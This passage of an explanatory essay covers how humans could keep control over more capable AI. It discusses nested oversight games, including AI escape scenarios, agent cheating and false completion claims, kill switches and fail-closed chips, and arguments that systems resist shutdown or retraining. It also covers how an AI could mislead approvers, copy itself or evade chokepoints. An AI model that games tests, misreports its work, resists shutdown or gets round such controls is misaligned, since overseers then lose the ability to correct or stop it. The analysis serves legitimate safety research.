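| Mafia | Plays as one of five villagers trying to identify a secret killer | Improves both sides, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Inspects a program for a hidden fault | Improves both sides, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
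| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a story told by a third model | Improves monitors but hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The debate forecast is less than two percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, where the forecasts are much lower, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so every figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation from the fitted lines. The forecasts generally get worse as the gap widens further.

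The effects of greater skill are more encouraging than the totals. On three of the four sets of debate questions, better judges were harder to fool, while better debaters did no better. On the fourth, neither side improved much. In the code game, stronger saboteurs wrote more faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should give the overseer an initial advantage, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than it helps the opponent.

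The games differ from real oversight in several ways. The overseer was always an AI model, so the games don't test the first step in the chain, where a human has to judge a machine. The opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to, and a system that acquired a harmful aim in training may behave differently. Real debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps were independent. In practice, an error at one step could make the next error more likely, or a later overseer could catch it.

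### When a longer chain helps

A worked illustration shows what adding steps can and can't do. Suppose that both sides gain from general ability at the same rate. The formula from Engels and colleagues for the success of the whole chain can then be written as

success = [1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

where G is the total gap in points and n is the number of equal steps. A is the overseer's advantage, meaning how far her game rating would exceed that of an opponent with the same general ability. These are the results for a gap of 400 points:

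| Overseer's advantage | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap lowers her chance of success. A 200-point step is easier than a 400-point one, but she still wins it only 24 per cent of the time, and she has to win twice. With a 400-point advantage, she wins each 200-point step 76 per cent of the time, so she wins both 58 per cent of the time, which is better than her chance with a single 400-point step. With four steps, she wins each one 85 per cent of the time, but her chance of winning all four falls to 52 per cent.

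Splitting the gap into steps therefore helps only if the game favours the overseer, and only up to a certain number of steps. Even against an opponent of equal general ability, an overseer with a 400-point advantage loses one game in eleven, so each extra step adds a risk that making the steps smaller cannot remove. Engels and colleagues showed that, as the overseer's advantage grows very large, the best step size approaches about 174 points. A gap of 1,500 points would then need about nine steps.

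If the gap is bounded, the chain needs a limited number of links, and a large enough advantage could make it fairly reliable. If the gap is unbounded, the chain has to keep growing, and its chance of success falls towards zero. With the same 400-point advantage and 200-point steps, a chain that covers 2,000 points succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. To avoid this decline, the overseer's advantage would have to keep growing with the models' ability, or the opponent would have to reach the upper plateau.

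Repeating the whole process adds risk too. If each round of nested oversight carried a 10 per cent risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would drop below half after seven rounds.

### Mistakes without an opponent

All these games have an opponent who is trying to win. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a chain of AI researchers could fail even if none of the models is scheming, because they could produce a convincing but mistaken case that the next model is safe.

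They expect this because much safety research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they test its honesty, study weaker models and examine its internal workings. Someone then has to decide what those results imply about a situation nobody has observed.

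People also make mistakes at this, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. They point to flawed ratings, the volume of work to review, and mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's subject to the model being tested. The safety case for a very capable model may also come to depend on arguments that no human can follow.

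Scientists have usually been able to correct bad judgements by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. A developer who wrongly approves a dangerous model may not get a second attempt, and in a chain, that model would also help to judge its successor.

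So far, this claim rests on argument and indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they are concerned about harder research tasks, where a reviewer has no failed test to look at.

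### Use at AI companies

Researchers have worked on these methods for years, but Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. They say the field has made progress in limited settings. A company may be using debate or a similar method without disclosing it, but outsiders have no record of how well it works.

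Less formal AI help is common. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff had "really no choice but to ask another astra" (one of the company's models) to read what the first had produced. They also describe automatic reviews as part of Anthropic's safeguards. An AI reviewer may catch many faults, but this kind of review lacks the main safeguard in debate, an opponent with a reason to expose errors. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that did the work, it probably shares that model's blind spots.

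### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems have had more success at writing the corrective training signal when people can measure the fault in advance. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced several safety failures in language models with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which agents worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and inventing claims that a source doesn't support.

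Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper explaining it and submit its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents and rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

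For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and interpret the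 result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and excluded those attempts. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since this counts only the cheating that monitoring caught. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the final review of suspicious attempts by agents running on the same model, the sort of shared judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

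A smaller experiment came closer to nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly ahead of it on an index of general capability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and brought the early Opus model to 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

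So a weaker model can do much of the work of correcting a slightly stronger one. But this was a single test across a small capability gap, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve the audit score itself, so that score may overstate the result. In the main study, the same kind of audit served as an independent test.

People still made the most important judgements in both experiments, deciding which faults mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can detect, and note that agents have no measure to improve when a fault is unknown or too rare to measure. They also expect that harder faults may appear only in work that lasts days, which would make each experiment much slower. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier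 to get.

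## The view that physical and legal control works at any gap

Scalable oversight is meant to keep human judgement useful as AI systems improve. Some writers rely instead on powers that take little judgement to use. A model that can out-argue every reviewer at a company still runs on chips in a building, and someone with access to that building can cut the electricity. The model then stops running, however intelligent it is.

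This view concerns the execute step. Its supporters can accept that people may fail to notice a danger or hesitate to act, and still hold that physical and legal controls will work if people use them, however wide the capability gap becomes.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. Power depends on where people put the system and what they connect it to. For example, a trading program can't buy shares without a brokerage account, however capable it is, but even a mediocre one can lose a fortune if it has a bank's full credentials.

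According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, the dispute about superintelligence is mainly about whether growing capability leads to growing power. People who fear a loss of control tend to assume it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think that depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

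Their argument is stronger for a wide capability gap than for an unbounded one. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's, but say they don't know what comes after it. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction matters because people decide what AI systems are permitted to do. If it is wrong, a more capable system could gain power by persuading those people to grant it more permissions.

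Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cutoff switch is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." Cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough, and defenders who know where a system is running can also isolate it with ordinary security tools. Vermeer considers a global cutoff almost impossible, and RAND has studied more speculative responses to an AI that has spread.

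Access powers also appeal to people who are unsure how AI systems work internally. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on external factors, such as a system's intended use and operating environment, because researchers understand too little about how capabilities and behavioural tendencies contribute to a loss of control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to deter each other's reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, which they think would be relatively easy. A state could disable a rival's data centre without knowing how the model inside it worked.

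### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to make the argument more exact. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, divides an agent's impact on the world into three parts:

impact = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, by which he means skill at picking the hypotheses that will turn out to be right, given fixed knowledge and computing resources. K is the relevant knowledge the agent can use. C is control, the set of actions the agent can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers discoveries, the second the use of existing know-how, and the third what an agent can do through access alone.

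A system with the highest possible intelligence, moderate knowledge and little control (I = 1, K = 0.5, C = 0.1) has an impact of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. A much less intelligent system with the same knowledge but far more control (I = 0.1, K = 0.5, C = 0.8) has an impact of 0.04 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.24. If a system has no control, every term is zero. As a historical comparison, Luuk cites rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm. He also argues that Archimedes, however clever, could not have produced the theory of relativity because he lacked the mathematics and experimental results behind it.

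The formula illustrates the view but isn't evidence for it, because its form guarantees that control always matters at least as much as intelligence. A small increase in C raises the total by 1 + K + IK times that increase, while the same increase in I raises it by only KC times that increase, and KC can't exceed 1. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and doesn't claim to have measured anything.

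Luuk also caps intelligence at 1, a level beyond which more of it makes no material difference. This cap rules out an unbounded gap. The formula treats intelligence (I) and control (C) as separate quantities, although a clever system might use its intelligence to gain control. Luuk addresses that possibility outside the formula, arguing that an organisation can split duties between people and require approval through a separate channel, so that fooling one employee does not give access to anything critical.

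### The simulation

Luuk also ran a simulation in which an agent extends its abilities by testing hypotheses. The digital version has 100 real hypotheses, a tenth of which the agent has already confirmed, and 900 that lead nowhere. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Every test takes one unit of time, however intelligent the agent is.

Intelligence is the probability of choosing the best available hypothesis instead of picking at random. It is 10 per cent for the "regular" agent and 90 per cent for the "superintelligent" one. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would be productive, an agent with intelligence β picks a productive one with probability

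β + (1 − β)r

If 1 per cent are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time and the regular agent 10.9 per cent, a ratio of about 8.3. If half are productive, the ratio is only 1.7, because random guessing also works well. The ratio can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Luuk then added ten authorisation chokepoints, which represent safeguards such as sign-off by several people. He put them at the hypotheses that the most other hypotheses depend on, and made each take 20 units of time instead of one. In the physical version, an ordinary test takes 100 units and a chokepoint takes 500. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that each agent took to make all the gains available to it.

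| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Superintelligent agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the regular agent from 8.6 times to 2.8. They added 56 units to the regular agent's time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's, which would otherwise have been only 10.5. Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. The chokepoints gave defenders more time, but the superintelligent agent still finished sooner with them than the regular agent did without them.

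Luuk gives both agents the same delay at each chokepoint and describes these as delays "that no amount of intelligence can bypass". The result depends on this assumption, which critics of this view reject. A capable system might mislead the person who approves requests or find a route that needs no approval.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Two chokepoints, at 20 units each, account for about all of the 41 extra units. If the superintelligent agent could get through each in two units, it would finish in about 13 units, while the regular agent would still take 146. Its advantage would then be about 11-fold, larger than with no chokepoints, because the safeguards would mainly slow the less intelligent agent.

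Chokepoints in the simulation are also weaker than real ones in one respect, because they always open once the agent has waited, whereas a human approver can refuse. But the approver needs good judgement to refuse the right requests, and a wide capability gap takes that judgement away.

Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority, and a superintelligent agent will find it, then control is ultimately futile and only alignment remains. But he argues that the agent would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before defenders responded. Whether it could do so depends on the system. He is least confident about purely digital settings, where an agent with the right credentials could move money or reconfigure cloud servers before anyone reacted. He proposes putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring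 a physical key or several people's approval for critical actions. He also expects commercial pressure to weaken these safeguards over time because they slow the work.

### When execution needs no understanding

Shutting a system down without understanding it requires knowing everywhere it is running and controlling everything that keeps it running there. Data centres have backup batteries and generators, so cutting the mains may not stop the servers. Cutting the network connection isolates a system but leaves it running. A software command is less dependable than a circuit breaker, because the command passes through computers that the system may be able to alter.

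For compute allocation to work without the administrator understanding the system, someone must meter all the compute the system can use, and the system must be unable to change the meter or the quota. A quota of 1,000 chips at one cloud provider doesn't limit a copy that runs on chips rented elsewhere under another name. Even a perfectly enforced quota can stop being safe, because it limits only chips and hours, and better software may let the same number of chip-hours support a more capable system next year.

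A release committee can withhold a model it doesn't understand as long as it controls every copy. It loses that power if someone steals the weights or an employee leaks them. Withholding a model from the public doesn't limit the company's own use of it, so the committee also needs authority over internal use and over the tools that staff connect to the model. Luuk recommends that developers restrict models to giving advice by default and require explicit approval before a model acts on its own.

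One company's decision has no effect on another's. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that developers will probably publish the weights of highly capable models if governments continue to regulate lightly. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause extinction.

Law can extend physical control to machines that a government doesn't own. A regulator can order a cloud company to stop a customer's job, and a bill in the US Congress would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to shut their products down. The law gives a model no reason to obey such an order, but a company that refuses could lose staff, property and customers. Legal control therefore works however wide the capability gap is, if the people who hold the machines are within the government's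 reach and can still switch them off.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a doubt about that last condition. Central bank independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change the bank's mandate, and occasionally do. To have the same hold over a superintelligent system with a role in government, human institutions would have to be able in practice to override something more capable than they are. The paper draws on philosopher Philip Pettit's view that an agent dominates others if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it never does. People can usually reduce domination by reforming an institution, for instance by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials, but reform may not help if the capability gap itself causes the domination.

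This objection is strongest when an AI system runs the offices that would have to carry out an order to stop it, and weaker when the system only gives advice and people still operate the machines. A legislature that wants to remain able to override the system has a reason to keep the power supply, the servers and the police under human control, whatever else it delegates.

### Deleting weights and keeping them

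Weight deletion has the strictest condition of the four access powers, because people have to find every copy. Deleting 95 per cent of the copies may achieve almost nothing, since anyone with a remaining copy can duplicate it, whereas shutting down 95 per cent of the servers running a model stops most of what the model is doing.

Suppose a developer has a 99 per cent chance of finding and erasing each copy. If the chances are independent, it has an 82 per cent chance of erasing all of them when there are 20 copies, and a 37 per cent chance when there are 100. A developer can improve its odds by making few copies and logging each one. It can also encrypt the stored weights and destroy the key, which makes all the encrypted copies useless at once. Destroying the key doesn't help with a copy that someone has already decrypted, and ordinary chips need decrypted weights to run a model. After an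 open release, the developer can't count the copies.

Even after every copy of a model is erased, its developer can train a similar one if it has enough compute, because it still has the training data, the code and staff who know what worked. Barnett and Scher treat the security of algorithmic secrets (the methods behind a model) as a separate problem from the security of its weights. Without control over both, deletion only delays the model's return by the time it takes to train a replacement. That delay will probably shrink as chips and training methods improve.

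Some developers have also decided to keep old models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make past models available again and to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the downsides of retiring models, including costs to users who value them, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and to the models' own welfare.

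A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the first of its models to go through the full retirement process. It made an exception and kept that model available, but did not promise the same for later models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic usually shuts older models down completely because the cost of running them rises with their number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitment to preserve weights but noted that it ends if the company does. He suggested arranging for others to take over the weights until they are safe to release.

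Preserving a model's weights makes a mistaken shutdown reversible, so an overseer who can't tell whether the model is dangerous has less to lose by stopping it. Researchers can also study the stored model after an incident. But somebody might steal or restart a dangerous model that hasn't been deleted. The weights do nothing in storage, so safety depends on who can get at the storage and connect it to enough chips. A developer could disconnect the storage from every network and require several people to open it. It could also decide that some models are too dangerous to keep, but deleting a model covered by the commitment would break a public promise.

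### Controls that stop the system by default

A fail-closed control stops an AI system unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run, whereas an ordinary stop button leaves the system running if nobody presses it or the signal fails to arrive. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that manufacturers could build a fail-closed control into every data-centre chip. The chip would not operate unless it received a message from "the authorities" every minute. Nitzberg also said that an AI kill switch is so far more an aspiration than a reality.

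Digital signatures are one way to do this. The chip would hold a public key, which can verify the authority's messages but can't be used to forge them. Each message would also contain a new number, so that nobody could replay an old one. Blocking the signal would stop the chip, so a system trying to keep running would have to alter the chip, obtain the authority's secret key or persuade the authority to keep sending. Attackers could still block the signal to shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers, so fail-closed chips suit training runs better than essential services.

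The control also has to tolerate ordinary faults. Suppose one message in 10,000 gets lost. At one message a minute, a single chip would miss one about once a week, but a training run on 10,000 chips would lose a chip about once a minute. If a chip stopped only after missing three messages in a row, accidental stops would be very rare as long as the losses were unrelated. But the chip would also run about two minutes longer after the authority withdrew permission.

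Nobody could approve 1,440 messages a day by hand, so a computer would have to send them. Permission would then renew automatically until a person noticed a problem and intervened, much as with a stop button. The authority could instead require a person to inspect the system and renew permission once a week. A neglected system would then stop by itself, but a dangerous one could run for up to a week, and the inspection would depend on the inspector's judgement. Fail-closed chips make shutdown more reliable, particularly if the people in charge are out of reach or someone has cut their communications, but they do much less to help those people decide when to withhold permission.

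### The chip supply

Building a control into advanced AI chips is practical because few places make them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to uranium, which states could secure to limit nuclear weapons, and describe Taiwan as central to chip production. A requirement imposed at these few factories would cover new chips wherever they ended up, including in data centres that no regulator had found. Shutdown could then depend less on people knowing where a system is running, which is the hardest condition to meet.

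Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know reliably where high-end chips are by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and using features such as geolocation. They consider adding geolocation to a chip's firmware (its built-in software) a well-defined technical problem. They think it is harder to enforce export controls, report suspicious shipments to allies and verify that owners have taken old chips out of use.

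Chips already in use pose a similar problem. Suppose a new rule requires a keep-alive control on all new chips, and the number of chips in the world doubles every year. After three years only an eighth of all chips would lack the control, but the number without it might not have fallen. If those chips were enough to run a dangerous model, the rule would not stop it. A firmware update might add the control to older chips, but only if their owners installed it or regulators could make them.

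The concentration may not last either. Hendrycks and colleagues advise the United States to make advanced chips at home, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. More factories would make the supply safer, but regulators would have more places to watch. A government with its own factories would also depend less on other countries' consent.

Barnett and Scher want states to use controls on chips early, as part of an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development worldwide. They doubt that anyone could control a superintelligent system with today's methods, but they value compute controls because these could stop developers from building one, so no superhuman system would be running on the chips to resist the controls. They note that training a leading model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes such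 projects fairly easy to see, but that projects could become small enough for regulators to miss if developers learned to train equally capable models on far fewer chips.

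## The view that a capable enough system defeats every power

Cutting the power stops an AI system only if it is still running where people think it is, and if the people at the switch are free to use it. Some researchers expect a wide enough capability gap to undo both conditions, so that access powers eventually fail just as judgement powers do. Their argument has three premises:

1. For most goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
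2. A system that understands its situation knows that people can switch it off, and can predict what would make them do it.
3. If the gap is large enough, the system can act before they do, or win over the people who hold the switch.

The first premise gives the system a motive to contest control of the switch, and the third gives it the ability to win. The argument needs both, and evidence for one does not support the other. The second premise is the easiest to accept, because people discuss shutdown plans in public and developers train models on public text.

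### The motive

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes his summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a fear of death, a robot intelligent enough to see that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way would treat disabling the switch as part of fetching the coffee. Russell thinks the same is true of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

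Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized it as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. We can therefore expect very different agents to pursue them.

Suppose the robot delivers the coffee 95 per cent of the time when nobody interferes, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of the time. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A robot whose only goal was to deliver the coffee would disable the switch, even if the gain were a thousandth of a percentage point.

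*The Problem*, an introduction to this view by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same reasoning to retraining. A system retrained towards a new goal will stop working on its old one, so the old goal gives it a reason to avoid the retraining. If so, the argument covers the corrective training signal as well as shutdown. MIRI also expects the motive to strengthen as systems take on longer tasks, because a system has to keep working around setbacks to finish a large engineering project, and an attempt to stop it is another setback.

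### Thorstad's objection

The coffee robot has a single goal, but a real system may have many. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying in operation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. An agent may also care about people's wishes, which resisting shutdown would usually go against.

In the coffee example, suppose the robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and counts defying its owner as a loss of 0.2. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, and leaving it alone is worth 0.855, so the robot leaves it alone. Whether a system resists depends on its goals and the weight of each, which the instrumental argument doesn't specify.

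Thorstad adds that arguments about catastrophe need a stronger conclusion than the instrumental argument provides, namely that a system would resist being stopped even when carrying on would lead to disaster. A disaster would badly set back many goals, so an agent that usually prefers to keep running might still prefer to stop in that case.

Mathematical versions of the argument rely on similar assumptions. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing a shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects when they don't press it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad finds this condition implausible for an agent that cares about people's wishes and has just been asked to stop. He compares such an agent to his dog, which drops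 things when told to even if it would rather eat them.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function under which the system would have done as well as possible in training. Suppose one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the system can keep returning to produces an equally likely function under which a sufficiently patient system avoids shutdown. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the starting assumption because training shapes behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

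He also thinks a shutdown request is informative. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, the agent should conclude that something may be going badly wrong, which gives it a reason to comply if it wants to avoid disaster.

This reason becomes weaker as the capability gap widens. Suppose that a system's plans are dangerous 1 per cent of the time, and that its overseers request a shutdown in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A request then raises the probability of danger from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the overseers can no longer tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, the probability stays at 1 per cent because a request gives the system no evidence of danger. Thorstad's other reason for compliance doesn't have this problem, since an agent that values respecting people's wishes would stop even if it thought they were mistaken.

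So the first premise is incomplete rather than false, and the remaining dispute is about what goals training produces. MIRI answers that developers have no reliable way to give a system a particular goal or to check that it has one. Training rewards behaviour people can see, and a system with other goals could behave well until it had a real chance to do otherwise. Thorstad doesn't show that future systems will respect requests to stop, and he considers the existing experiments on shutdown too limited to settle the question.

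Developers may also be able to reverse a system's motive to resist shutdown. Conitzer discusses giving a system the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second-best option. The system would run inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with a shutdown button just outside it. A system able to break out would switch itself off, so greater ability would make shutdown more likely. Conitzer calls this argument "anything but watertight". The system might change the world in harmful ways to ensure it stayed off, and developers who wanted the work done might keep strengthening the enclosure.

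### The ability

MIRI argues separately that a superintelligent system could defeat any attempt to stop it. It asks readers to imagine such a system as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do. A week would give them about 200 years of thinking time. MIRI accepts that their technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. Luuk's simulation depended on this limit, since every test in it took the same time however intelligent the agent was. MIRI replies that good thinkers need fewer tests, and compares them to the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because they get few attempts. Neither side has measured how much testing a far more capable system could skip.

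MIRI also thinks that people will give such a system the access it needs. It concedes that a superintelligent system buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, could do no harm. But that system would be useless, and companies are building AI to have large effects on the world. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who separate capability from power. People can withhold power from a capable system, but they then give up much of its benefit.

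### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at the UK's foreign ministry asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His answer, *Can’t we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that can make any system hard to stop. He sets motive aside, and his examples include floods, banks and invasive weeds as well as AI. The last two columns of the table apply his properties to the four access powers and the capability gap.

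| Property | Meaning | Access powers it weakens most | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can respond | Shutdown, deployment decisions | The gap, if the system improves itself; deployment, if people give it wide access at once |
| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power or the harm it will do | All four, because nobody sees a reason to use them | Mainly the gap |
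| Robustness | It keeps running when some of its parts stop | Shutdown, weight deletion | Mainly deployment |
| Dependence | Stopping it would hurt people who rely on it | Shutdown, deployment decisions | Deployment, though people rely more on capable systems |
| Defence | It can protect itself or retaliate | Shutdown, compute allocation | Mainly the gap, unless people give it weapons or legal protection |
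| Expansionism | It copies itself or acquires more resources | Compute allocation, weight deletion | The gap, if the system makes the copies; deployment, if people do |

Sourbut thinks enough of any one property could make a system very hard to stop. Developers have commercial reasons to build in robustness, and to a lesser extent rapidity and dependence. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw and plan for someone cutting power to some of their machines. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres.

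A system can therefore be hard to stop without being more capable than its overseers or having any goal of its own. But this is mostly a problem for outsiders. A developer that spreads a service across many data centres knows where they are and can normally stop the software in all of them, while a police force would find this much harder without the developer's help.

Sourbut expects dependence to cause the most immediate difficulty, partly because people may become emotionally attached to AI systems. He expects imperceptibility, defence and expansionism mostly to come later, in systems that understand their own situation, although they could also arise from mistakes or malice.

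People run short of time when a danger develops quickly or is hard to notice. Quick reactions can make up for poor warning, and good warning can make up for slow reactions. Sourbut therefore considers faster shutdown mechanisms only a minor help. Cutting the shutdown time from ten seconds to one makes little difference to someone who notices the danger a month late.

Expansionism can produce both problems at once, because growth by doubling is easy to miss at first. If a system's copies doubled every day, one copy would become about 1,000 in ten days. If people noticed then and took another week to respond, there would be about 131,000. The system would eventually run out of computers, but Sourbut points out that a very large number are connected to networks. He thinks licensing and monitoring compute might help, but probably not once a self-copying system is loose. The fail-closed chips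 that Nitzberg proposed would work better here than an ordinary stop button, but only if they were in place before the system spread.

### RAND's three last resorts

If people act too late, they may have to stop copies of the AI in many countries at once. Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to do this in a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. These criteria exclude cutting power to particular data centres.

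The first option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, but a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage this would do without trying it.

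The collateral damage could be worse than the threat. The pulses might cripple power grids, and other nuclear states could mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived in shielded machines, people would have destroyed equipment they needed to fight it.

The second option, shutting down the Internet, is meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. To stop traffic from being routed, the United States would need to control nearly all the main backbone providers, many of which are abroad. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are headquartered in the United States. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

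People could not physically disconnect the whole Internet quickly enough to help. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and companies have laid or planned over 600 submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. Any of these measures would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it, without the Internet to help them coordinate.

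The third option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, while hunter-killer programs would find and remove the AI. These tools could cause less collateral damage than the other options, but they are still speculative. Vermeer warns that people might lose control of them too, and that they might not work against a sophisticated opponent.

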